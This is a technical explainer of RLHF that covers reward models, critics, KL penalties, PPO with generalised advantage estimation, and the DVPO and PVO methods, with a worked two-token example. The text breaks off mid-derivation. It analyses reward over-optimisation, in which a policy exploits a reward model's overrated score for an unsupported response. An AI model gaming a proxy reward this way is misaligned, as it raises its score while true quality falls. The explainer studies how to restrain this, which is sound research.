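# Keeping RLHF close to reference behaviour with learned value functions

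## What do the reference policy, the reward model and the critic do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarising a post or replying helpfully to a question. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from that second model.

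RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and as of late 2026 it is one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Developers typically run three other networks while training this policy with RLHF. They measure how far the trained model has moved from a frozen reference policy. A reward model scores finished responses, and a critic predicts that score while the response is still incomplete.

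### From demonstrations to a reward model

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. The policy starts as this SFT model, and a frozen copy usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, Lambert gives figures of about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for reward-model training and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

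To build the reward model, annotators read a prompt $x$ with two responses and mark the better one. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. Developers then take a language model, often the SFT model again, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number $R(x,y)$, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

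The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, which shrinks as the reward for the preferred response $y_w$ increases relative to the reward for $y_l$. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that annotators prefer $y_w$, and a difference of 4 to 98%.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state formally in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a survey for statisticians, not Lambert's textbook) that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper, shifted the scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

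A more serious limit is that the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. The network also scores other text, but no annotator's choice directly constrains those scores. They may be accurate if the network generalises well, or they may be badly wrong.

The reward model's score also doesn't show which token earned it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) says that developers normally apply the loss to the output at the final token and discard the outputs at all earlier positions, both in training and in use. A standard reward model therefore scores only complete responses, and another component has to estimate the value of a partial one.

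### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement-learning algorithms work on states, actions and rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe text generation in these terms as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. Its parts are:

- the state $s_t$, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far;
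- the action $a_t$, which is the next token;
- the transition, which appends the token to the text, so that $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ followed by $a_t$;
- the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which comes from the reward model.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ as $R(x,y)$ for the finished response $y$ if $a_t$ is the end-of-sequence token, and as zero for every other token. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward counts the same however many tokens precede it.

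This process is unusual in two ways. First, its transitions are deterministic. Writing "the" always produces the same next state, the existing text with "the" added, whereas a robot's push can send a cup to different places. All the randomness comes from sampling from the policy. Second, the reward is extremely sparse, since the whole response receives one number even if it is hundreds of tokens long.

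RLHF can also treat the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two views are equivalent without discounting. They still lead to different algorithms, because only the token-level view has intermediate states for a critic to evaluate. Rafailov and colleagues call the usual practice contradictory, because developers learn the reward for whole responses and then optimise the policy token by token.

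### Values, advantages and the Bellman equation

Value functions fill in what the sparse reward leaves out. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the standard definitions for undiscounted text generation. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from the partial response $s$ if policy $\pi$ writes the rest. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes everything after it. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own choices gives $V$:

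$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is positive for a token that does better than the policy's average choice at that point.

The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one. Because transitions are deterministic, it takes a simple form, where $s'$ is the text after appending $a$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^\pi(s').$$

The value $V$ is zero after the end token. The reward $r$ is zero for every earlier token, so for those tokens the equation reduces to $Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s')$. The value of choosing a token in the middle of a response therefore equals the value of the text with that token added.

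Nobody can compute these values exactly for a real model, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation. The critic is a network that learns to estimate them, usually a language model of similar size with one numerical output per token. InstructGPT's developers started theirs from the weights of the reward model, according to Lambert. In the standard recipe, the reward model then stays fixed, while the critic has to keep learning because $V^\pi$ changes whenever $\pi$ does. Some algorithms don't use a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

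How wrong is a given critic? One check needs no knowledge of the true values. For an estimate $\hat Q$, the Bellman error at a token is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q(s',a') \,\Big].$$

For the exact $Q^\pi$, this gap is zero at every token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds action values by minimising the average of the squared gap, with a modification for tokens missing from the preference data. The bracket contains the critic's own estimate of a later state, and using such an estimate as a training target is called bootstrapping. It avoids waiting for the end of the response, but lets an error about a late token spread to the tokens before it.

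If a critic estimates $V$ instead of $Q$, its one-step gap, $r(s,a) + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, can be nonzero at individual tokens even when the critic is perfect. The gap then equals the token's advantage, which averages to zero over the policy's choices. So a large gap at one token may mean that the critic is wrong, or just that the policy picked an unusually good token.

Neither version of the check tests whether the reward is correct. A critic with no Bellman error anywhere perfectly predicts the reward model's score, so its predictions reproduce any mistakes in that score.

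### Policy iteration and the KL penalty

Policy iteration alternates between estimating the current policy's values (evaluation) and shifting probability towards tokens with positive advantage (improvement). The new policy has new values, so the algorithm repeats both steps. With exact values and no limit on what the policy can represent, a full improvement step never lowers the expected reward, as measured by whatever reward function the developers supplied. Practical RLHF approximates both steps with sampled responses and gradient updates, most famously in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

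Left alone, this loop would chase the reward model's score wherever it led. Developers hold it back with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At a single state it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is zero when the two agree. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the trained policy abandons one of the two tokens, the divergence rises to only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. It increases little when the trained policy gives up a common token, but a great deal when it adopts one to which the reference policy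 gave a tiny probability.

The usual training objective subtracts this divergence from the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The KL strength $\tau$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. At $\tau = 0.1$, moving 10 nats away lowers the objective unless it adds at least one point of reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a sum over tokens, and an algorithm can apply the penalty one token at a time.

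Lambert reports that this is still the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026, although many developers of reasoning models turn it off when they train on answers that a program can check.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

The restraint is meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward (the score from the reward model in use) while the gold reward stalls or falls. The proxy stands in for the gold reward, which ideally comes from people's own judgement. In most experiments, a larger reward model takes the annotators' place and provides the gold reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this substitution to Gao and colleagues (2023).

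Dai and colleagues argue that one of the main causes is extrapolation. Training leads the policy to write responses unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model overrates some of them. If they are right, the choice of reference policy matters a good deal, and there are three candidates.

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model in the KL penalty. It is usually the SFT model, though developers sometimes use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

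The behaviour policy $\beta$ is the next-token distribution of the data on which the reward model was trained. Dai and colleagues borrowed the term from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. A token is supported in a given context if $\beta$ gives it positive probability there. In practice, researchers have to estimate $\beta$ with a network, whose output probabilities are never exactly zero, so they require a probability above some small threshold $\varepsilon_\beta$. Support indicates that the reward model's training data contained some evidence about the token in that context. It does not indicate quality, because the data include losing responses as well as winning ones.

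The sampler $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the responses in the current training batch. It exists because generating text is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch (commonly one to four, according to Lambert) before generating a new one. PPO limits how far the policy moves from the sampler within a batch, but this does little to limit the total distance the policy moves over training, because the sampler is updated with every batch.

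In the canonical recipe, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes it, the SFT model writes the response pairs that annotators compare, and also serves as the reference policy and the initial policy for RL training. Under this setup, a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference also stops it from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives as one of the penalty's two purposes.

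But the assumption often fails. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference policy can differ from the one that generated the preference data. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of many models. Asked for the name of South Africa's president, Flan-T5-XXL gave Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 gave Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. If a developer trains a reward model on such pairs and then fine-tunes a third model, the behaviour policy is a mixture of several models, and the reference policy may respond very differently from them.

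A finite dataset leaves gaps even when the SFT model generated every pair. If the SFT model gives a token probability 0.01 in some context, and that context appears 50 times in the data, the chance that the token never follows it is $0.99^{50}$, about 61%. The reference policy will still generate that token occasionally, and the reward model will have to extrapolate to score it.

### Notation

From here on, $\beta$ means the behaviour policy and $\tau$ means the KL strength. The original papers use these letters in different ways. Many have written $\beta$ for the KL strength since at least *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Liu and colleagues first write $\tau$ for the KL strength, switch to $\beta$ partway through, and later use $\beta$ for the reliability of an annotator. Brown and colleagues use $\tau$ for the KL strength and $\beta$ for a separate penalty on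 moving away from the previous version of the policy. They write the reference policy as $\pi_b$, which could be mistaken for a behaviour policy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other symbols in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | reference policy | $\pi_b$ (Brown and colleagues); $\rho$ (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*) |
| $\beta$ | behaviour policy | $\pi_{\text{src}}$, for the model that wrote the pairs (*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*) |
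| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | sampler | $\pi_k$ (Dai and colleagues) |
| $\tau$ | KL strength | $\beta$ (Lambert; Rafailov and colleagues) |

### A two-token example

We can compare the methods on a toy problem small enough to work by hand. Every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the first token is A, the second is c or d, each with probability 0.5. If the first token is B, the second is e with probability 0.99 or z with probability 0.01. The second token ends the response and brings the reward.

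| Response | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Proxy reward | True reward | Second token in the preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A d | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| B e | 0.495 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B z | 0.005 | 6 | −2 | no |

The proxy and the true reward agree on every token except z, the one unsupported token. The reference policy's expected reward is 1.275 under the proxy and 1.235 under the true reward. The gap is small at this point because the reference policy produces z only once in 200 responses.

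The error is still large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, proxy scores of 6 for "B z" and 2 for "A d" predict that annotators would choose "B z" 98% of the time, whereas the true rewards imply about 2%. A policy that always wrote "B z" would have an average proxy reward of 6 and an average true reward of −2, at a KL divergence of $\log 200$, or about 5.3 nats, from the reference policy.

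## How does the reward model's score reach each token during policy iteration?

The reward model scores "B z" as a whole, but PPO has to change the probabilities of B and z separately. PPO therefore computes an advantage for each token from the score, the KL penalty and the critic's predictions. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the critic's predictions count and whether changing the critic can restrain the policy.

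### One iteration of PPO

The sampler $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes a response of $T$ tokens to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished responses. The algorithm then assigns a reward to every token. In the standard form, which *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out, every token carries a KL term and only the last one also carries the score:

$$r_t = -\tau \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T. \end{cases}$$

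*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the per-token rewards for one summary. The reward model's score, 4.50, is at the end-of-sequence token, and all the other rewards are KL penalties.

A token gets a small bonus when the sampler gives it less probability than the reference policy does, because the log-ratio is then negative. Averaged over the sampler's choices, however, the term is always a penalty, equal to $\tau$ times the KL divergence at that state. Longer responses accumulate more of this penalty, which could keep a model from learning to reason at length, as *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\tau = 0.05$, and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. At 0.05, a token that is ten times as likely under the sampler as under the reference policy loses about 0.12 points.

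Next, the critic estimates a value $\hat V(s_t)$ for every prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far). It is trained by regression to minimise the squared gap between each estimate and the sum of the rewards that followed. Those rewards include the KL terms, so the critic learns to predict what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL-shaped return.

From these estimates the algorithm computes the one-step gap at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds the gap at a token to the gaps at all later tokens, with shrinking weights:

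$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The last step changes the policy. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the sampler. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

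$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the new policy makes it 20% more likely than the sampling policy did, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping with this value averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, compared with −0.39 without clipping.

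These limited steps compound because each batch has a new sampler. In the two-token problem, one batch can raise the probability of z after B from 1% to 1.2%, and the next can raise it to 1.44%. After 13 such batches, the probability is above 10%.

### How an error in one score spreads to earlier tokens

Suppose that the critic is perfect, so that it predicts the proxy reward exactly, and leave the KL term aside. Its value for a prefix $s$ can still differ from the true value:

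$$V^\pi_{\text{proxy}}(s) - V^\pi_{\text{true}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - R_{\text{true}}(x,y)\big].$$

The critic's error on a prefix is the reward model's average error on the responses that the current policy would generate from that prefix. As the policy changes, the same reward model can produce a small critic error early in training and a large one later.

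In the two-token problem, the reward model overrates "B z" by 8 points. The reference policy follows B with z only 1% of the time, so the critic overrates B by just 0.08 and correctly ranks A (1.5) above B (1.05). But z has an advantage of $6 - 1.05 = 4.95$, so PPO makes z more likely whenever the sampler produces it. If z has probability $p$ after B, the critic's value for B is $1 + 5p$, while the true value is $1 - 3p$. Once $p$ passes 0.1, the critic ranks B above A (if the continuations of A haven't changed), and PPO begins to reinforce B too, although the true value of B has fallen to 0.7. A KL penalty of ordinary strength ($\tau = 0.1$) hardly interferes, since it takes only about 0.014 points off the value of B when $p$ is 0.1.

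Dai and colleagues observed that a language model writes more responses with unsupported tokens as RLHF training goes on. They paired each response from training with the initial model's response to the same prompt. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which response was better 75.91% of the time. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

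A more accurate critic can't repair this, so a restraint has to change the critic's target, the reward or the policy update.

### When do the critic's values change the policy?

Writing out the first two terms of the GAE sum shows where the critic's values enter:

$$\hat A_t = \big[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big] + \gamma\lambda\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+2}) - \hat V(s_{t+1})\big] + \dots$$

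The value of the next state, $\hat V(s_{t+1})$, appears twice, with coefficient $\gamma$ in the first bracket and $-\gamma\lambda$ through the second. Its total coefficient is $\gamma(1-\lambda)$. The values of later states partly cancel in the same way. With $\gamma = 1$, the whole sum becomes

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l r_{t+l} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) \;-\; \hat V(s_t).$$

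At $\lambda = 1$, the middle sum vanishes. The advantage is then the total reward that followed, minus $\hat V(s_t)$. That last term is a baseline, which is the same number whichever token the policy chooses at $s_t$. Its contribution to the expected gradient of the unclipped objective is

$$-\hat V(s_t) \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s_t)} = -\hat V(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0,$$

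because the probabilities always sum to 1. So even a wildly wrong critic leaves the expected gradient unchanged at $\lambda = 1$, and only affects how noisy it is. Clipping makes this slightly inexact, since the sign of the advantage determines which side of the clip applies. That is a side effect, though, and not a dependable way to steer the policy. The example PPO code in Lambert's textbook computes advantages as returns minus values, so its critic is a baseline of this kind.

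When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's values for later states affect which tokens PPO reinforces. Suppose someone lowers $\hat V$ at B by 4 points to discourage responses that start that way. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of choosing B doesn't change. The advantages of e and z both rise by 4, which cancels out on average. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of B falls by $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$, and at $\lambda = 0$ by the full 4 points.

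Even a coefficient of 0.05 adds up over the many states in a long response. For a token 100 places before the end, the final score enters the advantage with weight $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, while the critic's values for the 100 states in between have a combined weight of 0.994. The two weights are roughly equal for a token 14 places before the end. If the critic lowers the value of each of the $n$ prefixes after a bad token by $c$ points, that token's advantage drops by $c(1 - \lambda^n)$, which approaches $c$ as $n$ grows.

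In the analysis by Schulman and colleagues, $\lambda < 1$ biases the gradient only when the value function is inaccurate. They warn that this bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. A critic used to restrain the policy is deliberately inaccurate, at least as a prediction of the proxy reward, and it restrains the policy through the same bias that they wanted to keep small. Accidental errors in the critic also bias the gradient, so the critic must otherwise be accurate.

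Developers use values of $\lambda$ below 1. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* set it to 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a study of long chains of reasoning, used 1 for the critic's training target and 0.95 for the advantages in the policy update. *VAPO* (2025) adopts the same separation, recommending 1 for the critic so that the final score doesn't fade before it reaches early tokens, and a smaller value for the policy so that training converges faster.

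### Where a restraint can enter

The usual KL penalty is part of the reward, so it works at any $\lambda$, and if an early token leads the policy into a passage where it departs far from the reference, the later penalties also count against that token. Its drawback is that it applies to every departure from the reference policy, including those that the preference data support.

A restraint can instead change the critic's target and leave the rewards unchanged. Dai and colleagues do this by giving unsupported tokens a fixed minimum value. In PPO with GAE, such a restraint changes the expected update only through the $(1-\lambda)$ sum, so the policy's $\lambda$ must be below 1 for it to have an effect. If the critic's own $\lambda$ is 1, the target for each prefix is the observed return, and a low value at one prefix doesn't lower the targets for earlier prefixes, whereas below 1, bootstrapping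 carries the low value back to them.

The remaining place is the policy loss, where PPO applies its clip and GRPO adds a KL term for the reference policy. This KL term acts only at the token where the algorithm computes it, so it doesn't penalize an earlier token that led to later divergence from the reference policy.

The effect of a loss term also depends heavily on how the developer estimates the KL divergence. If the developer differentiates the plain log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for tokens sampled from the current policy, the expected gradient is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is zero, so the term adds noise without restraining the policy. GRPO's loss uses $u - 1 - \log u$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Its average value is correct, but its average gradient is that of the opposite divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}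 \| \pi_\theta)$. If the policy raises z from 1% to 50% after B, the usual divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is 1.61 nats and the opposite one is 0.64. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists both loss terms as biased, the first with unstable training and the second with stable training. It also notes that adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, up to a scaling factor, when the training data come from the current policy.

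| Where the restraint enters | Example | Does it discourage earlier tokens that led to the problem? | Effect of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | KL term in $r_t$ | Yes, through the summed rewards | Works at any $\lambda$ |
| Critic's target | Minimum value for unsupported tokens | Yes, through the values of later prefixes | No effect on the expected unclipped gradient at $\lambda = 1$ |
| Policy loss | KL term in GRPO | No | None |

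### Pretraining the critic on preference data

So far, preference data have reached the policy through a reward model, and the critic has learned from that model's scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that training the critic alongside the policy adds no information, because no new human judgements arrive during policy training. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a value model before policy training starts, freezes it, and uses it as the critic throughout, with no reward model in the policy-training loop.

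The value model estimates $Q$ for a partial response and a next token. It also receives sample question-and-answer pairs from a policy, as a clue to how that policy would continue. Training minimises the squared one-step Bellman error,

$$\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)^2,$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of zero until the last token. The final reward can be a numerical rating of the response, or simply +1 for a preferred response and −1 for a rejected one. In one comparison, the value model ranked 67% of held-out pairs correctly with the ±1 labels and 64% with scores from a reward model.

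DVPO then takes PPO's clipped policy steps, using the frozen $Q$ as the advantage. It doesn't use GAE or $\lambda$, so all the preference signal comes from the critic. Huang and colleagues also kept a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the frozen critic was not the only restraint on the policy in their experiments.

The DVPO experiments used two base models that were fine-tuned for the study and two models that were already instruction-tuned. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

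| Starting model | Arena-Hard: start / PPO / DVPO | AlpacaEval 2: start / PPO / DVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 10.4 / 13.5 / 15.1 | 8.19 / 11.54 / 12.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 10.3 / 11.7 / 11.8 | 9.79 / 11.14 / 11.33 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 / 19.4 / 24.7 | 17.11 / 19.62 / 27.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.6 / 36.3 / 39.2 | 34.38 / 34.98 / 42.59 |

DVPO beat PPO in every comparison, but on the fine-tuned 8B model the differences were only 0.1 and 0.19 points, and the results have no error margins. The savings in memory and time are clearer. On the 3B model, DVPO used 27.5 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 41.4 GB for PPO, and took 13 seconds per step, compared with 23.

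With Llama 3 8B, the frozen critic also ranked pairs of responses more accurately than PPO's critic (68.1% against 60.6%). On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. This comparison somewhat favours DVPO, since PPO's critic learns to predict returns under the current policy, not to rank finished responses.

Huang and colleagues support the design with a lemma: if the pretrained values and the values derived from a reward model are both close to $Q^\pi$ on the data, they give nearly the same policy gradient. The lemma is true, but it assumes most of what needs to be shown. $Q^\pi$ changes as the policy changes, and a frozen network can track it only through the sample answers it receives. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and that it needs preference data covering the relevant responses.

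Freezing the critic does seem to offer one protection. Suppose a frozen critic in the two-token problem holds the reference policy's values, 1.5 for A and 1.05 for B. B's value then stays at 1.05 however likely z becomes, so the error on "B z" can no longer make B attractive. But the preference data don't contain z, so the value model has to extrapolate to estimate z's value, just as the reward model did. Huang and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track proxy and gold reward during training, so their results leave open whether DVPO reduces over-optimisation.

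The DVPO paper's own example also suggests caution about values for single tokens. The question was "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" In the response that began by denying Beijing is an island, the value model gave "not" a value of 0.21. In the response that called it an island, "is" got −0.62, which looks right. But the next word in the correct response, "an", got −0.46, almost the same as the −0.48 for "an" in the wrong one. If the values were exact, an almost unavoidable word would have nearly the same value as the word before it. DVPO uses these values directly as advantages, so it would discourage "an" in the correct response too.

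### Matching values to preferences over pairs

A one-step Bellman loss needs a reward for each step, but preference data compare whole responses. In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) point out that the statistical guarantees for a learned reward $\hat r$ cover the difference in total reward between two trajectories (for text, two complete responses), not the reward at each step. Their method, preference-based value optimisation (PVO), fits the value function to those differences.

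Take any candidate value function $f(s,a)$, and let $V_f(s) = \max_a f(s,a)$. Its induced reward is the reward under which $f$ would satisfy the Bellman equation for an optimal policy:

$$r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_f(s')\big].$$

Write $r_f(y)$ for the sum of induced rewards along a trajectory $y$. PVO first fits $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs, then chooses $f$ to minimise the value alignment loss over $N$ pairs of trajectories:

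$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \big[r_f(y_n^0) - r_f(y_n^1)\big] - \big[\hat r(y_n^0) - \hat r(y_n^1)\big] \Big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the Bellman errors of $f$ add up to the same total on both trajectories of every pair, even if the error at every step is nonzero. An error that adds the same amount to both totals cancels, which suits pairwise data because such data identify only reward differences. Kang and Oh hypothesize that the ordinary one-step loss amplifies reward-model errors by passing them from state to state, while their loss spreads them over the trajectory.

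For text, the deterministic transitions simplify the induced reward to

$$r_f(y) = V_f(x) + \sum_t \big[f(s_t,a_t) - V_f(s_t)\big].$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the term $V_f(x)$, so it cancels. PVO would then fit the difference between the two responses' summed token advantages to the difference in their rewards.

Kang and Oh prove that PVO finds a policy within $\eta$ of the best possible expected reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$, given $M$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled pairs, where

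$$M = O\!\left(\frac{C^2 \kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\eta^2}\right), \qquad N = O\!\left(\frac{C^2 V_{\max}^2 H^2 \big[\log(|\mathcal P| H/\delta) + \log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)\big]}{\eta^2}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $V_{\max}$ bounds the values, and $\kappa$ is large when some preferences are nearly certain. $\mathcal R$, $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal F$ are the sets of reward, transition and value functions that the algorithm can choose from. Halving $\eta$ takes four times as much data, which is the best achievable rate.

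The proof assumes that these sets contain the true reward, the true transitions and the $Q$-function of every policy. It also assumes that rewards and values are bounded, that preferences follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that one policy generated all the trajectories independently. Kang and Oh call that policy the reference policy, but it corresponds to the behaviour policy $\beta$.

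The most demanding condition concerns the concentrability coefficient $C$, which measures how much larger an error can be under a policy that PVO might return than it typically is in the data. For example, a value function might be wrong only about "B z", while a policy always writes "B z". If one in 200 responses in the data is "B z", the ratio is about 10, and $C^2$ multiplies the data requirement by about 100. If the data-generating policy could never write "B z", the ratio would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee.

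PVO has no term that penalises poorly covered responses, so the theorem needs good coverage for every policy that the method might return. An earlier method by the same researchers, APPO, does include pessimism (Kang and Oh, 2025, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*). It trains the policy against a reward model chosen to be plausible but to make the policy do badly compared with the data. APPO needs coverage of only the optimal policy, but the amount of unlabelled data it needs grows as $1/\eta^4$.

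The tests of PVO used simulated control tasks. Across eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs each, PVO succeeded 67.6% of the time on average, against 55.0% for APPO. Implicit Q-learning, which uses the same networks with an ordinary one-step loss, reached 56.3%, so the new loss probably accounts for most of the gain. But with 500 labels on one of the button-pressing tasks, APPO succeeded 64% of the time and PVO 39%.

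These experiments also differ from the theorem in how they obtain a policy. The theorem is about a policy that always takes the highest-value action, whereas the tested version imitated actions from the dataset, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. Imitation keeps a policy near its data whatever the critic's loss, so the results don't show that the value alignment loss alone would keep a language model near its data.

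## How can a penalty for leaving the reference policy be written as a value function?

PPO's critic estimates the values of the current policy, so its target changes as the policy trains. The values of the best possible policy under the KL penalty, however, stay fixed throughout training. A short set of equations defines them, and for text, a developer can estimate them from the reference model's samples.

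### The soft Bellman equations

Start with the choice of one token. The model has written a partial response $s$. For each possible next token $a$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the most that any policy could earn from there on, counting the final reward and subtracting $\tau$ times all later KL divergence. The next-token probabilities should then maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

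To find the maximum, define

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}.$$

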